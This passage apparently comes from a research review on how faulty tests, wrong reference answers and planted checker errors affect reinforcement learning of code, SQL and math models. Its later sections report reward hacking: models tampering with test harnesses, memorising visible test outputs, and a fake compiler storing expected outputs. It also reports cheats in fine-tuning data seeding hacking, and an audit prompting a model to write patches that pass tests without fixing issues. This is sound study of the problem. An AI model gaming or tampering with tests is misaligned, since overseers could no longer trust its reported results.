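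Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained on the same two datasets, and CodeContests-O led by only 0.8 points. Before training, they ran Qwen3-32B ten times on each problem with the CodeContests+ tests and kept only problems with a pass rate between 20% and 90%. This removed the problems on which CodeContests+ rejected everything, which left CodeContests-O much less to improve. They also used a stronger model and cut CodeContests+ to about 40 tests per problem, the number CodeContests-O already had. That cut should have helped CodeContests-O.

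### Raising strictness with few new false negatives

*CodeHacker* varies strictness more cleanly than any other experiment so far. Its agent starts from a wrong submission that the CodeContests+ tests accept and the official judge rejects. It reads the program, runs small experiments on it and searches for a valid input that makes it fail. For programs that compare strings by their hashes, one of the agent's tools constructs two different strings with the same hash.

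Before this search, the agent attacks the validator and the checker for each problem and repairs any weakness it finds. For problems that need a checker, the rates after each step were:

| Tests | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 95.34% | 82.18% |
| With improved validators | 95.50% | 82.08% |
| With improved checkers as well | 96.62% | 84.04% |
| With the new tests as well | 96.38% | 96.05% |

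The new tests raised the true negative rate (TNR) by 12 points and lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by 0.2 points. For problems with a single valid output, the TNR rose from 85.7% to 96.3% and the TPR fell by 0.2 points. The TNRs would probably be lower on programs the agent has never seen, because it wrote its tests to break submissions from the same pool used to measure these rates.

The team then trained Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing reward, once on CodeContests+ and once on CodeContests++. The training problems came from Codeforces and the 287 evaluation problems from AtCoder, another contest site. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of problems solved at pass@1:

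| Training | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
| CodeContests++ | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

Training with the original tests raised the number of problems solved by 4, and training with the hardened tests raised it by 12. The difference of 8 problems is 2.8 points, close to the 3.1 points that Cai and colleagues gained by enlarging CodeContests+, but 8 problems is still a small number. Each pass@1 score corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests that each model gave only one answer per problem. Each model solved about 30 more problems with five attempts than with one, so on many problems a single answer could have been right or wrong. The pass@5 results rank the suites in the same order, with 157 problems solved after training on CodeContests+ and 163 after training on CodeContests++.

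### Models trained to write tests

Other teams used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the tests. In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test writer earned reward for valid tests that a code model failed, and the code model earned reward for passing them. Both models improved together, so accuracy in that setup doesn't show how good the tests were. The team therefore also generated fixed suites with three versions of the test writer and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on each. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks of short programming tasks, with 32 answers per task.

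| Source of the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.21 |
| Test writer before training | 55.40 |
| Test writer after fine-tuning | 56.22 |
| Test writer after adversarial training | 56.75 |
| Tests supplied with the dataset | 56.23 |

The best suite beat the worst by 1.4 points, and even the worst produced three quarters of the best suite's gain. Wang, Yan and colleagues took their training problems from KodCode, where language models wrote the tests, so they probably compared one kind of generated test with another. But they describe the dataset's own tests as human annotations and conclude that their model can replace human test writers.

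Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained a single model to write both programs and tests. At first, a test earned reward if the reference solution passed it. Later, it also had to make a particular wrong program fail. The reward for programs came only from the dataset's own tests, not from those the model wrote. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on LiveCodeBench after training on both tasks, compared with 18.5% after the same number of steps on programs alone. Learning to write tests may help a model write programs, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of rewarding programs with stricter tests.

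### Why naive tests did as well as HardTests

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with the naive tests scored 0.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench than the one trained with HardTests, which has generator programs and inputs designed to catch slow solutions. The model trained with CodeContests+ came between them, and the order was reversed on the Codeforces problems. All the gaps were half a point or less, and the simplest explanation is chance, so the results are probably not enough to rank the three suites.

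The naive tests were also better than their name suggests. Models that write tests directly often get the expected output wrong, but Zhang and colleagues used the reference solution to check and revise these tests. They also reimplemented HardTests, and their version may have been weaker than the original. Their brief description of it mentions generator programs and outputs from a reference solution, but not the inputs aimed at particular mistakes or the special judging functions. He and colleagues' own measurements showed that leaving out the inputs aimed at mistakes clearly lowered precision.

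The limit of 40 tests is a less likely cause. The original HardTests has an average of 39 tests per problem, so the limit would remove few. The limit affects CodeContests+ more because that suite has about 100 tests per problem. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, cutting CodeContests+ from 97 tests to 62 lowered performance by 0.4 points, and cutting it to 25 lowered performance by 3.1 points.

The strength of the model probably matters too. HardTests' advantage in precision over TACO's tests was smaller on programs by stronger models, and much of that advantage came from catching slow programs. If Qwen3-32B writes fewer slow programs, a suite designed to catch them helps less.

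## Naturally faulty tests and labels on easy programs and database queries

On contest problems, training with strengthened tests usually produced a slightly better model. Zhang, who wrote the leaky-suite study, found almost no benefit on MBPP's short Python exercises. In two studies of database queries, correcting the training data raised accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, far more than in any contest experiment. The main fault in the Python exercises was missing tests, whereas many of the reference answers for the database queries were wrong.

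### Leaky tests on short Python exercises

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises, using GRPO with groups of 8 and no KL penalty. Half the runs took their reward from the original tests, and half took it only from the extra tests in MBPP+, which has a much larger test suite. Each half had five seeds, trained for 400 steps with all other settings the same. The trained models then wrote eight programs for each of 292 unseen exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar collection. Zhang scored both groups of models with the extra tests.

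In training, 58.8% of programs earned a reward under the original tests and 50.4% under the extra tests, a difference of 8.37 points. On the unseen exercises, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The higher training reward under the original tests therefore came from lenient marking, with no matching gain in skill.

Before the experiment, Zhang decided that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the result is well within that limit. But training raised accuracy by only about 2 points in total, so it is still possible, given the interval, that the leaky tests reduced the gain by a third. When Ye and colleagues trained 7B models on contest problems, better tests increased the gain from training by about a sixth. The same proportional increase here would be about 0.3 points, which is too small for this experiment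 to detect.

The runs were also short. The published counts imply 6,400 programs per run, or about 26 per exercise. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and again found no clear loss of accuracy. But Llama's interval on the MBPP exercises alone extended past the 1.5-point margin.

### How many of the accepted programs were wrong

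Zhang also measured the leak before training by sampling 16 programs per exercise from the model. The extra tests rejected 15.3% of the programs that the original tests had accepted. This is a share of accepted programs, not of wrong ones, so it is not a false-positive rate. If the extra tests were always right, the original tests would have a precision of 84.7%.

However, the extra tests are often wrong. During training with the original tests, 2,821 programs earned reward but failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all of them and confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the programs cluster in a few exercises. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters, but the reference solution that supplied the expected outputs has a bug, so the tests expect 0 for "Aaa" when the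 answer is 1. Another exercise requires a whole number as input, but three of its tests supply decimals.

The experiment therefore compared a suite that was too lenient with one that was too strict. If a program counts as right unless the audit confirmed it was wrong, the original tests had an FPR of about 9% and the extra tests had an FNR of about 8%. For very large groups, the mean-field formula then gives learning speeds of 92% and 91% of the speed with a perfect suite. By this estimate, the two suites should train almost equally good models, as they did. The estimate is rough because the formula assumes random errors and these errors are systematic. Zhang did not check this explanation by training with a repaired version of the extra tests.

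### Why the wrong programs did not spread

During training on the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in the other two models either, even in runs of 800 steps, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

Rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were concentrated in 77 of the 250 exercises, where they made up 45.9% of rewarded programs, compared with 2.1% in the rest. In about 12% of the groups with any rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extra tests. If those programs were really wrong, the updates from those groups favoured only wrong programs.

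Zhang concludes that the leaky tests rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach new ones. Zhang picked 11 exercises with a recurring wrong output and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On 9 of the 11, among programs that passed only the original tests, the same wrong output was at least as common before training as after it. The policy also did not settle on one wrong program, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs on the exercise with the largest persistent leak were different.

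In Moya and colleagues' theory, whichever is more common, correct programs or wrong programs that pass the tests, gradually becomes even more common relative to the other. But training on 26 programs per exercise leaves little time for this to happen.

There is weak evidence that training without the extra tests hurt performance specifically on exercises with leaky tests. On 47 such exercises that the models had not seen, those trained with the extra tests scored 1.6 points higher, but they had no lead on the other unseen MBPP exercises. Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, and with the DeepSeek model the difference was 1.4 points in the opposite direction.

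### Wrong reference answers in database queries

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The training software runs the model's query and a reference query, and rewards the model if the results match. A wrong reference can therefore cause the software to reject correct queries and accept queries that repeat the reference's mistake.

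Zhu and Choi (2026) give an example of a faulty reference query in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*. The task is to count the male users who posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query uses a threshold of 10 likes instead and counts a user once for every tweet above it, so a correct query would normally return a different number and receive no reward.

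Zhu and Kang drew 600 random examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL collection, and found and corrected faults in 372 of them (62%). They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected examples, with groups of 16 and ten passes through the data. On 498 test questions with checked answers, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. An algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards did not close the gap, even when given the 62% fault rate, which does not identify which questions are faulty.

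Zhu and Choi extended the corrections to about 2,500 examples. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 11.0 to 16.1 points higher on four benchmarks after training on the corrected examples than after training on the original BIRD set. Zhu and Choi changed the reference query in 52% of the examples, the question in 26% and the accompanying background notes in 18%, so some of the benefit may come from clearer questions rather than more accurate rewards.

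Training a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, on the original data lowered its accuracy by 7.0 and 5.0 points on two versions of the test, while training it on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0. The comparison is imperfect because the original set is 3.8 times as large and the run on it used a modified reward.

The models also learned to repeat errors in the faulty reference queries, many of which count duplicates because they lack the keyword DISTINCT. A model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. This kind of error carries over to new questions, whereas a bug that passes the tests of one Python exercise may have no equivalent in the next.

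### Wrong answers the policy can reproduce

A wrong reference answer can mislead the policy only if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label of this kind active. If the policy never gives the wrong answer, the label is inactive and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

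Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some of the answers with inactive labels, which are strings the model was unlikely to write. With 10% of the labels inactive, average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 44.5%. With 50% inactive, it reached only 36.1%, so even labels that never reward a wrong answer limit the improvement when they remove half the training problems. *DE-Venus* (2026) tested both inactive and active labels on the same model and describes active labels, which can reward wrong answers, as the harder case. With 90% active labels, accuracy fell sharply, even with a method that replaces suspect labels with the policy's most common answer.

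Zhu and Kang ran a related test on mathematics problems in which every label was wrong. Some runs used the own mistakes of the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as labels, and others used random labels, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The model earned 149% more reward when trained on its own mistakes than on correct labels. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards errors the model already tends to make and discourages it from exploring alternatives.

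Yet the random labels did more damage than the model's own mistakes, leaving it 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. When trained on its own mistakes, the model finished 8.5 to 10.0 points below one trained on correct labels, but with one attempt per problem it still scored slightly higher than before training. That small gain may come from formatting, since a reward just for putting the answer in a box did at least as well. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on its own mistakes solved fewer problems than before training.

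Zhu and Kang do not explain why random labels were worse. One possibility is that the policy's answer sometimes matched a random label by chance, and GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success, however poor the reasoning behind it. Labels taken from the model's own mistakes at least reward an ordinary attempt at the problem.

Gupta and Joshi classify both the leaky MBPP tests and these mathematics labels made from a model's own mistakes as errors that the policy cannot exploit. The 149% increase in reward fits poorly with that classification of the labels. In both cases the policy could reach wrong answers that earned reward, so reachability alone does not explain why the labels did so much more harm than the leaky tests.

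### Why the costs differed

| | MBPP tests | BIRD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a known fault | 77 of 250 (31%) | 372 of 600 (62%) |
| Right answers on faulty problems | nearly all accepted | often rejected |
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | 32 to 685 billion |
| Answers sampled per problem in training | about 26 | 160 |
| Gain from the replacement tests or corrected data | 0.2 points | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

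The most important difference is probably how often right answers are rejected. The original MBPP tests accepted about 99% of the programs that passed the extra tests. J was therefore rarely negative, even where the tests also accepted wrong programs, and a right program earned at least as much reward as a wrong one. A wrong reference query, however, can reject every right answer. If it also accepts some wrong ones, J is negative for that question, and the mean-field theory predicts that the policy will get worse at it. Zhu and Choi required each corrected query to return a different result from the original, so the old references would usually have rejected a right answer.

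Nobody has tested this explanation by removing only the false negatives or only the false positives. The closest evidence comes from a further change Zhu and Choi made to the reward. A wrong query can match a correct reference by coincidence. For example, averaging item prices instead of order totals gives the same result if every order in the database contains one item. In pilot runs with Kimi-K2.6, a tool that checks whether two queries are equivalent rejected 32.8% of the rewarded queries, about twice the corresponding share on MBPP. Zhu and Choi cut the reward for such queries from 1 to 0.8 and added penalties for not checking the query against the background notes. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 2.8 and 3.8 points on the two versions of the test. This suggests that false positives matter but do less harm than wrong references. The evidence is indirect because Zhu and Choi made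 both changes at once and false positives still received most of the reward.

The faulty tests may also have done less damage because the Python exercises were easy. The policy solved about half of them, and for every 100 correct programs in training, the original tests accepted about 8 that the audit confirmed as wrong. On all but the easiest contest problems, TACO's tests accepted between 26 and 415 wrong programs from a 7B model for every 100 correct ones. The 7B models that Ye and colleagues trained also gained nothing from stronger tests on easy problems. But no experiment has compared equally leaky tests on easy and hard problems, and contest problems differ from MBPP in other ways too.

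The share of sound problems may also matter. Yang and colleagues found that early in training, accuracy rose about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, before the wrongly labelled ones fell behind. They attribute this to shared weights, which let learning on sound problems also help on faulty ones. In their analysis, this benefit disappears once too many labels are wrong. More than two thirds of the MBPP exercises had no known leak, while most of the BIRD examples were faulty. The BIRD models also sampled about six times as many answers per problem, which gave them more chances to learn the faults. Zhang's 800-step runs tested longer training, but only on models of about one billion parameters and the same 250 exercises.

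## When models learn to exploit the errors of a test

Unlike the bugs that passed the MBPP tests, leaving out DISTINCT could earn the database models reward on many different problems. Each reward makes a model more likely to repeat the error on other problems, where it can earn reward again.

Suppose a suite wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect programs. If the errors are random, every kind of incorrect program earns reward one time in twenty, so no kind gains on the others. If the errors are systematic, the suite might accept one kind every time and the rest never. Each reward then makes the policy write the accepted kind more often, which earns it more reward. The false-positive rate (FPR) on the policy's own programs rises even though the tests stay the same. Moya and colleagues' theory describes this process on a single problem. Experiments with planted errors show how far it can go when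 one exploit works on every problem.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The task comes from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates reasoning problems. Every answer can be checked exactly, so the team could put a deliberate fault in the checker and still measure true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps of DAPO, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. The table gives pass@1 on 500 fresh problems.

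| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
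| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered the Qwen model's score by at most 3.4 points, while the systematic false positives lowered it by 16 points or more, and one of them left the model unable to do the task.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned to use them differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Soon nearly every answer earned reward, right or wrong, so the rewards within each group became uniform and learning stalled. Models rewarded for "python" began to write code for the sum and made up its output, since they had no way to run it. Training reinforced this, and the models stopped doing arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues saw the same stalling and collapse when they repeated the main runs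 with three seeds, and later with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Systematic false negatives did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add text that fooled the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. But if a checker rejects every correct answer to a class of problems, the policy has no alternative that earns reward.

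### Which errors spread

To find out why some triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

C(t) = the mean of A* over all answers that contain trigger t

Here A* is the advantage an answer would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than the others in their group, and negative if they are right less often. The team then used about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo run for each. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. They give details for four:

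| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work led to a plateau. Phrases associated with poor work led to collapse if they were common at the start, and faded if they were rare. With the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over without giving an answer.

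Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two factors, shown in the fourth column. Because advantages average zero within a group, this product equals the covariance between containing the trigger and a perfect checker's advantage. But Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and the loss of accuracy in the four examples does not steadily rise or fall with the product. The harmless trigger has a product between that of the trigger that caused collapse and those of the two that caused plateaus. The product is more useful as a rough guide to three outcomes: collapse when it is clearly negative, little harm when it is slightly negative, and a plateau when it is positive.

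Conditional advantage also does not measure how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned reward for only 80% of the wrong answers that contained it, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit it at all, and learning was almost normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that cannot be the reason, because conditional advantage depends on a perfect checker's verdicts and is the same whether the faulty checker accepts the trigger always or half the time.

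Comparing pass rates explains this better. Answers that contain "python" are almost always wrong, so they pass about as often as the trigger works. Ordinary answers pass as often as they are right. Using the trigger therefore raises the pass rate only while ordinary accuracy is below the trigger's success rate. With a success rate of 50%, a model that starts at about 20% accuracy gains from the trigger until half of its ordinary answers are right. With 80%, the advantage lasts longer. This fits the Qwen run at that setting, which first headed towards collapse and began to recover after about 100 steps. With 100%, the trigger has an advantage as long as any ordinary answers are wrong.

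The same reasoning shows how a suite with a low FPR can ruin a model. Suppose 5% of a policy's programs are wrong but use a trick that always passes. The other 95% are ordinary attempts, which the suite always classifies correctly, and 20% of them are right. The suite accepts about 6% of wrong programs, so Youden's J is 0.94. If the errors were random, the mean-field formula for very large groups would predict learning at 86% of normal speed. But the trick passes five times as often as an ordinary attempt, so training favours it. The table shows what happens as the odds of using the trick repeatedly double, assuming for simplicity that ordinary attempts do not improve.

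| Doublings | Programs using the trick | Right programs | Programs that pass | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 46% | 11% | 57% | 51% |
| 8 | 93% | 1% | 94% | 94% |

In Moya and colleagues' simplest model, correct programs would become dominant here because they start out more common than the trick. That model covers a single problem, so the policy can settle on one correct program and repeat it. Under the table's assumptions, there are many problems, and the same trick works on all of them, but each needs its own correct program. In practice, the policy also gets better at solving problems without the trick, so the outcome depends on whether it learns the task or the trick faster.

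Egashira and colleagues found a related case in which the initial error rate was a poor guide to training results. One of their checkers accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. They then made it stricter by accepting errors on one side only, which roughly halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Training with the stricter checker produced worse models, especially with OLMo, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

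### Thin tests and interference with the harness

A program can earn undeserved reward from a test suite in two ways. It can run normally and pass because the tests miss its faults, or it can interfere with the test harness, for example by changing the code that decides whether it passed.

Stricter tests can close the first route, because a program with a missing edge case, an inefficient algorithm or a list of memorised answers will fail once the suite contains the right hidden input. They don't close the second, since a program that controls the verdict passes however many tests there are. Preventing that requires isolating the program from the harness or detecting the tampering. A high true-negative rate (TNR) doesn't rule out this weakness, because researchers usually measure it on programs with unintentional mistakes. A suite could reject 99% of those and still accept every program that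 tampers with the harness.

Incomplete tests pass many faulty programs that are not hacks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that built whole systems, such as a database or a compiler, from a written specification. The agents could see tests that covered each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the same features. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written each feature as a separate piece and the pieces did not share information. The study found that such failures were common and deliberate exploits were rare. The most blatant exploit was a "compiler" that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden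 ones, but the search kept the fake because it had the higher visible score.

Test files in software repositories have similar gaps and sometimes accept patches that do not fix the problem, as *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) documents.

### How often models learn to interfere

To measure harness interference, researchers need a task on which they can always tell a real solution from a fake one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns both. It earns reward if the returned test passes. A separate check, which never affects training, applies the original rules to the original puzzle. A response that passes the returned test but fails the separate check counts as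 a hack.

They trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for a few hundred steps, using a group size of eight, and show one training curve for each model. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, even though tampering would have earned as much reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned those six models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and the filter kept the cheats that worked. These made up about 1.2% of the solutions, or fewer than 200. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, however, hacking rose sharply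 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it peaked at 80% to 90% of answers. Their true accuracy fell as hacking rose. The other four models hacked little or not at all.

The best evidence that the cheats caused the hacking is that it stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning when the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data without them. True accuracy reached about 78%, higher than with any other remedy they tried. The fine-tuning data also affected how the model hacked. With the cheats included, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always attacked the test, as o4-mini's cheats had often done, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking by itself, always made the puzzle easier.

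More cheating examples generally led to earlier hacking. When three small models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, they started hacking soonest at 10% and 20%. But with 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% hacking, well below the 60% it reached without fine-tuning. Perhaps the honest examples, which made up the other 95%, gave it a better way to earn reward.

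Hacking also carried over to ordinary programming tasks. On HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per task, the share of passing solutions that a language model judge flagged as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder LeetCode problems the rates were 10% to 14%. Most of these hacks returned memorised answers to the visible tests, so the models had carried over a tendency to cheat rather than one particular method. The judge's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human ones, and some of the disagreement arose because hacks are hard to tell from genuine attempts with bugs.

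Khalifa and colleagues also cite a benchmark of interventions against hacking, for which another team trained Qwen3 4B on 992 LeetCode problems with a test harness that programs could tamper with. The team did three runs per setting, each for 200 steps in groups of 16. Before training, 0.09% of answers attempted the exploit. The policy learned the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end about 79% of its answers to new problems earned reward only by tampering. Another 14% tampered with the harness even though their programs were correct. Without the loophole, hacking stayed near zero.

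Both teams tried penalising hacks. In the Qwen3 4B benchmark, a penalty based on a perfect detector kept hacking at about 0%. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack. This could happen because a hack still earned more on average than an honest failure. A passing program earned 3.5 points, while an honest failure or a detected hack earned 0.5. If the detector misses one hack in ten, a hack earns 0.8 points on average.

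A penalty can also fail because GRPO rescales rewards. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. If a group of eight contains one hack and seven failed attempts, the hack's advantage is 2.65 with any of these penalties or with none. The penalty works only in groups that also contain a genuine solution, which then scores higher than the hack. Their penalties still kept hacking below 20%, presumably because the fine-tuned model could already solve many of the puzzles.

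Other attempts to produce hacking have been much less successful. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. The researchers trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the training in many ways, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In the run EleutherAI shows, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution whose bugs the tests missed.

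The number of loopholes may explain the difference from the Qwen3 4B benchmark. When the same exploit works on every problem, each success makes the model more likely to use it on all the others. With 26 kinds, most successes teach the model an exploit that it cannot use on the next problem. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models are also slow to generalise from one exploit to another. Its researchers fine-tuned several models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the tests, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

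### Whether stricter tests reduce hacking

No published experiment appears to have trained models on the same coding problems with test suites of different strictness and compared how often the models deliberately hacked the tests, though two studies come close.

Zhang trained models on the same MBPP exercises with leaky and with stricter tests. A search through the wrong programs that the leaky tests rewarded found no signs of deliberate hacking in any of the three models, so there was no observed hacking for the stricter tests to reduce. The models were also small and the exercises short.

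Zhao and colleagues did vary the tests and measure a form of hacking, but in agents that search for a good program, with no change to the model's weights. They first gave the agents only tests of single features, then added tests that combined features, and finally added combinations about as hard as the hidden tests. Their measure was the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates. The results were mixed:

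- On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 when the agents could see tests of combined features.
- On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.
- On several other tasks it barely changed.

They conclude that better tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and can backfire when the work is too hard. The gap between visible and hidden test scores is an imperfect measure of hacking, since incomplete programs that don't exploit the tests can also produce a gap. The gap can also shrink even if the program doesn't improve, because harder visible tests may lower the visible score.

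In theory, stricter tests could increase the advantage of interfering with the harness. Suppose a policy rarely tampers, tampering always works, and ordinary programs pass with probability q. In a large group, tampering then gets an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). This is 1.5 if thin tests pass 30% of ordinary programs, and 2.4 if stricter tests pass only 15%. The advantage rises because stricter tests reduce the reward for honest attempts but not for tampering. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang whose results fit this reasoning. Wu and Tang's models tried to overwrite the evaluator, failed, went back to honest attempts and later succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems. If this reasoning is right, a team should secure its harness before it makes the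 tests stricter.

### Whether structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their review that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how much performance is lost in each case. The results with planted errors strongly support this. The Qwen model lost 3.4 points with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points with one that accepted a single word.

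Other results show that the error rate can matter as much as the structure of the errors. The "python" trigger destroyed the models when it always worked but barely affected them when it worked half the time, although its structure was the same. Random errors can also do harm when training stops after a fixed number of steps. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of all right answers at random, although Egashira and colleagues classify this as a delay. Wrong reference answers also lowered the accuracy of Zhu and Kang's database models by 6 to 12 points, probably in part because of how many examples were faulty.

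The structure of a test's errors is also hard to judge without looking at the policy. The leaky MBPP tests rewarded the same bugs every time, as a planted trigger does, but those bugs did not spread. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the same harness, and only two learned to exploit it unprompted. Fine-tuning on data with cheats led to frequent hacking in only two of the other six. The "python" trigger did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model because the model never wrote the word. Gupta and Joshi account for such cases by calling a false positive exploitable only if the policy produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This makes their rule safer but less useful for prediction, since a team may have to train on the errors to learn which ones are exploitable.

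The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The clearest demonstrations of collapse use deliberately planted faults that a model can exploit on every problem. In code, a test harness that programs can tamper with is much more like those faults than a few missing tests are.

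## Audits of software-repair tasks used for training

Many coding agents train on repository tasks instead of contest problems. The agent gets a copy of a real software project and an issue (a bug report or feature request), and edits the code to resolve the issue. Each task comes from a past pull request, the set of changes the project's developers made to resolve that issue. Their code serves as the reference patch, and their tests, which the agent cannot see, determine the reward.

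Most task collections check only that the tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows a patch can earn the reward, but does not rule out tests that reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones. Both kinds of error are common because developers write their tests with one solution in mind and issues often leave details open, whereas contest problems usually state exactly which outputs are correct.

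### Wrong patches that pass

Shreshth Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* covers the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repository tasks, except for one whose reference patch failed in the test setup. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests and part of the reference patch, then produced up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. In the first version of the audit (June 2026), at least one patch passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, or 28.6%. Gupta and Joshi still cite this rate, as 28.5%.

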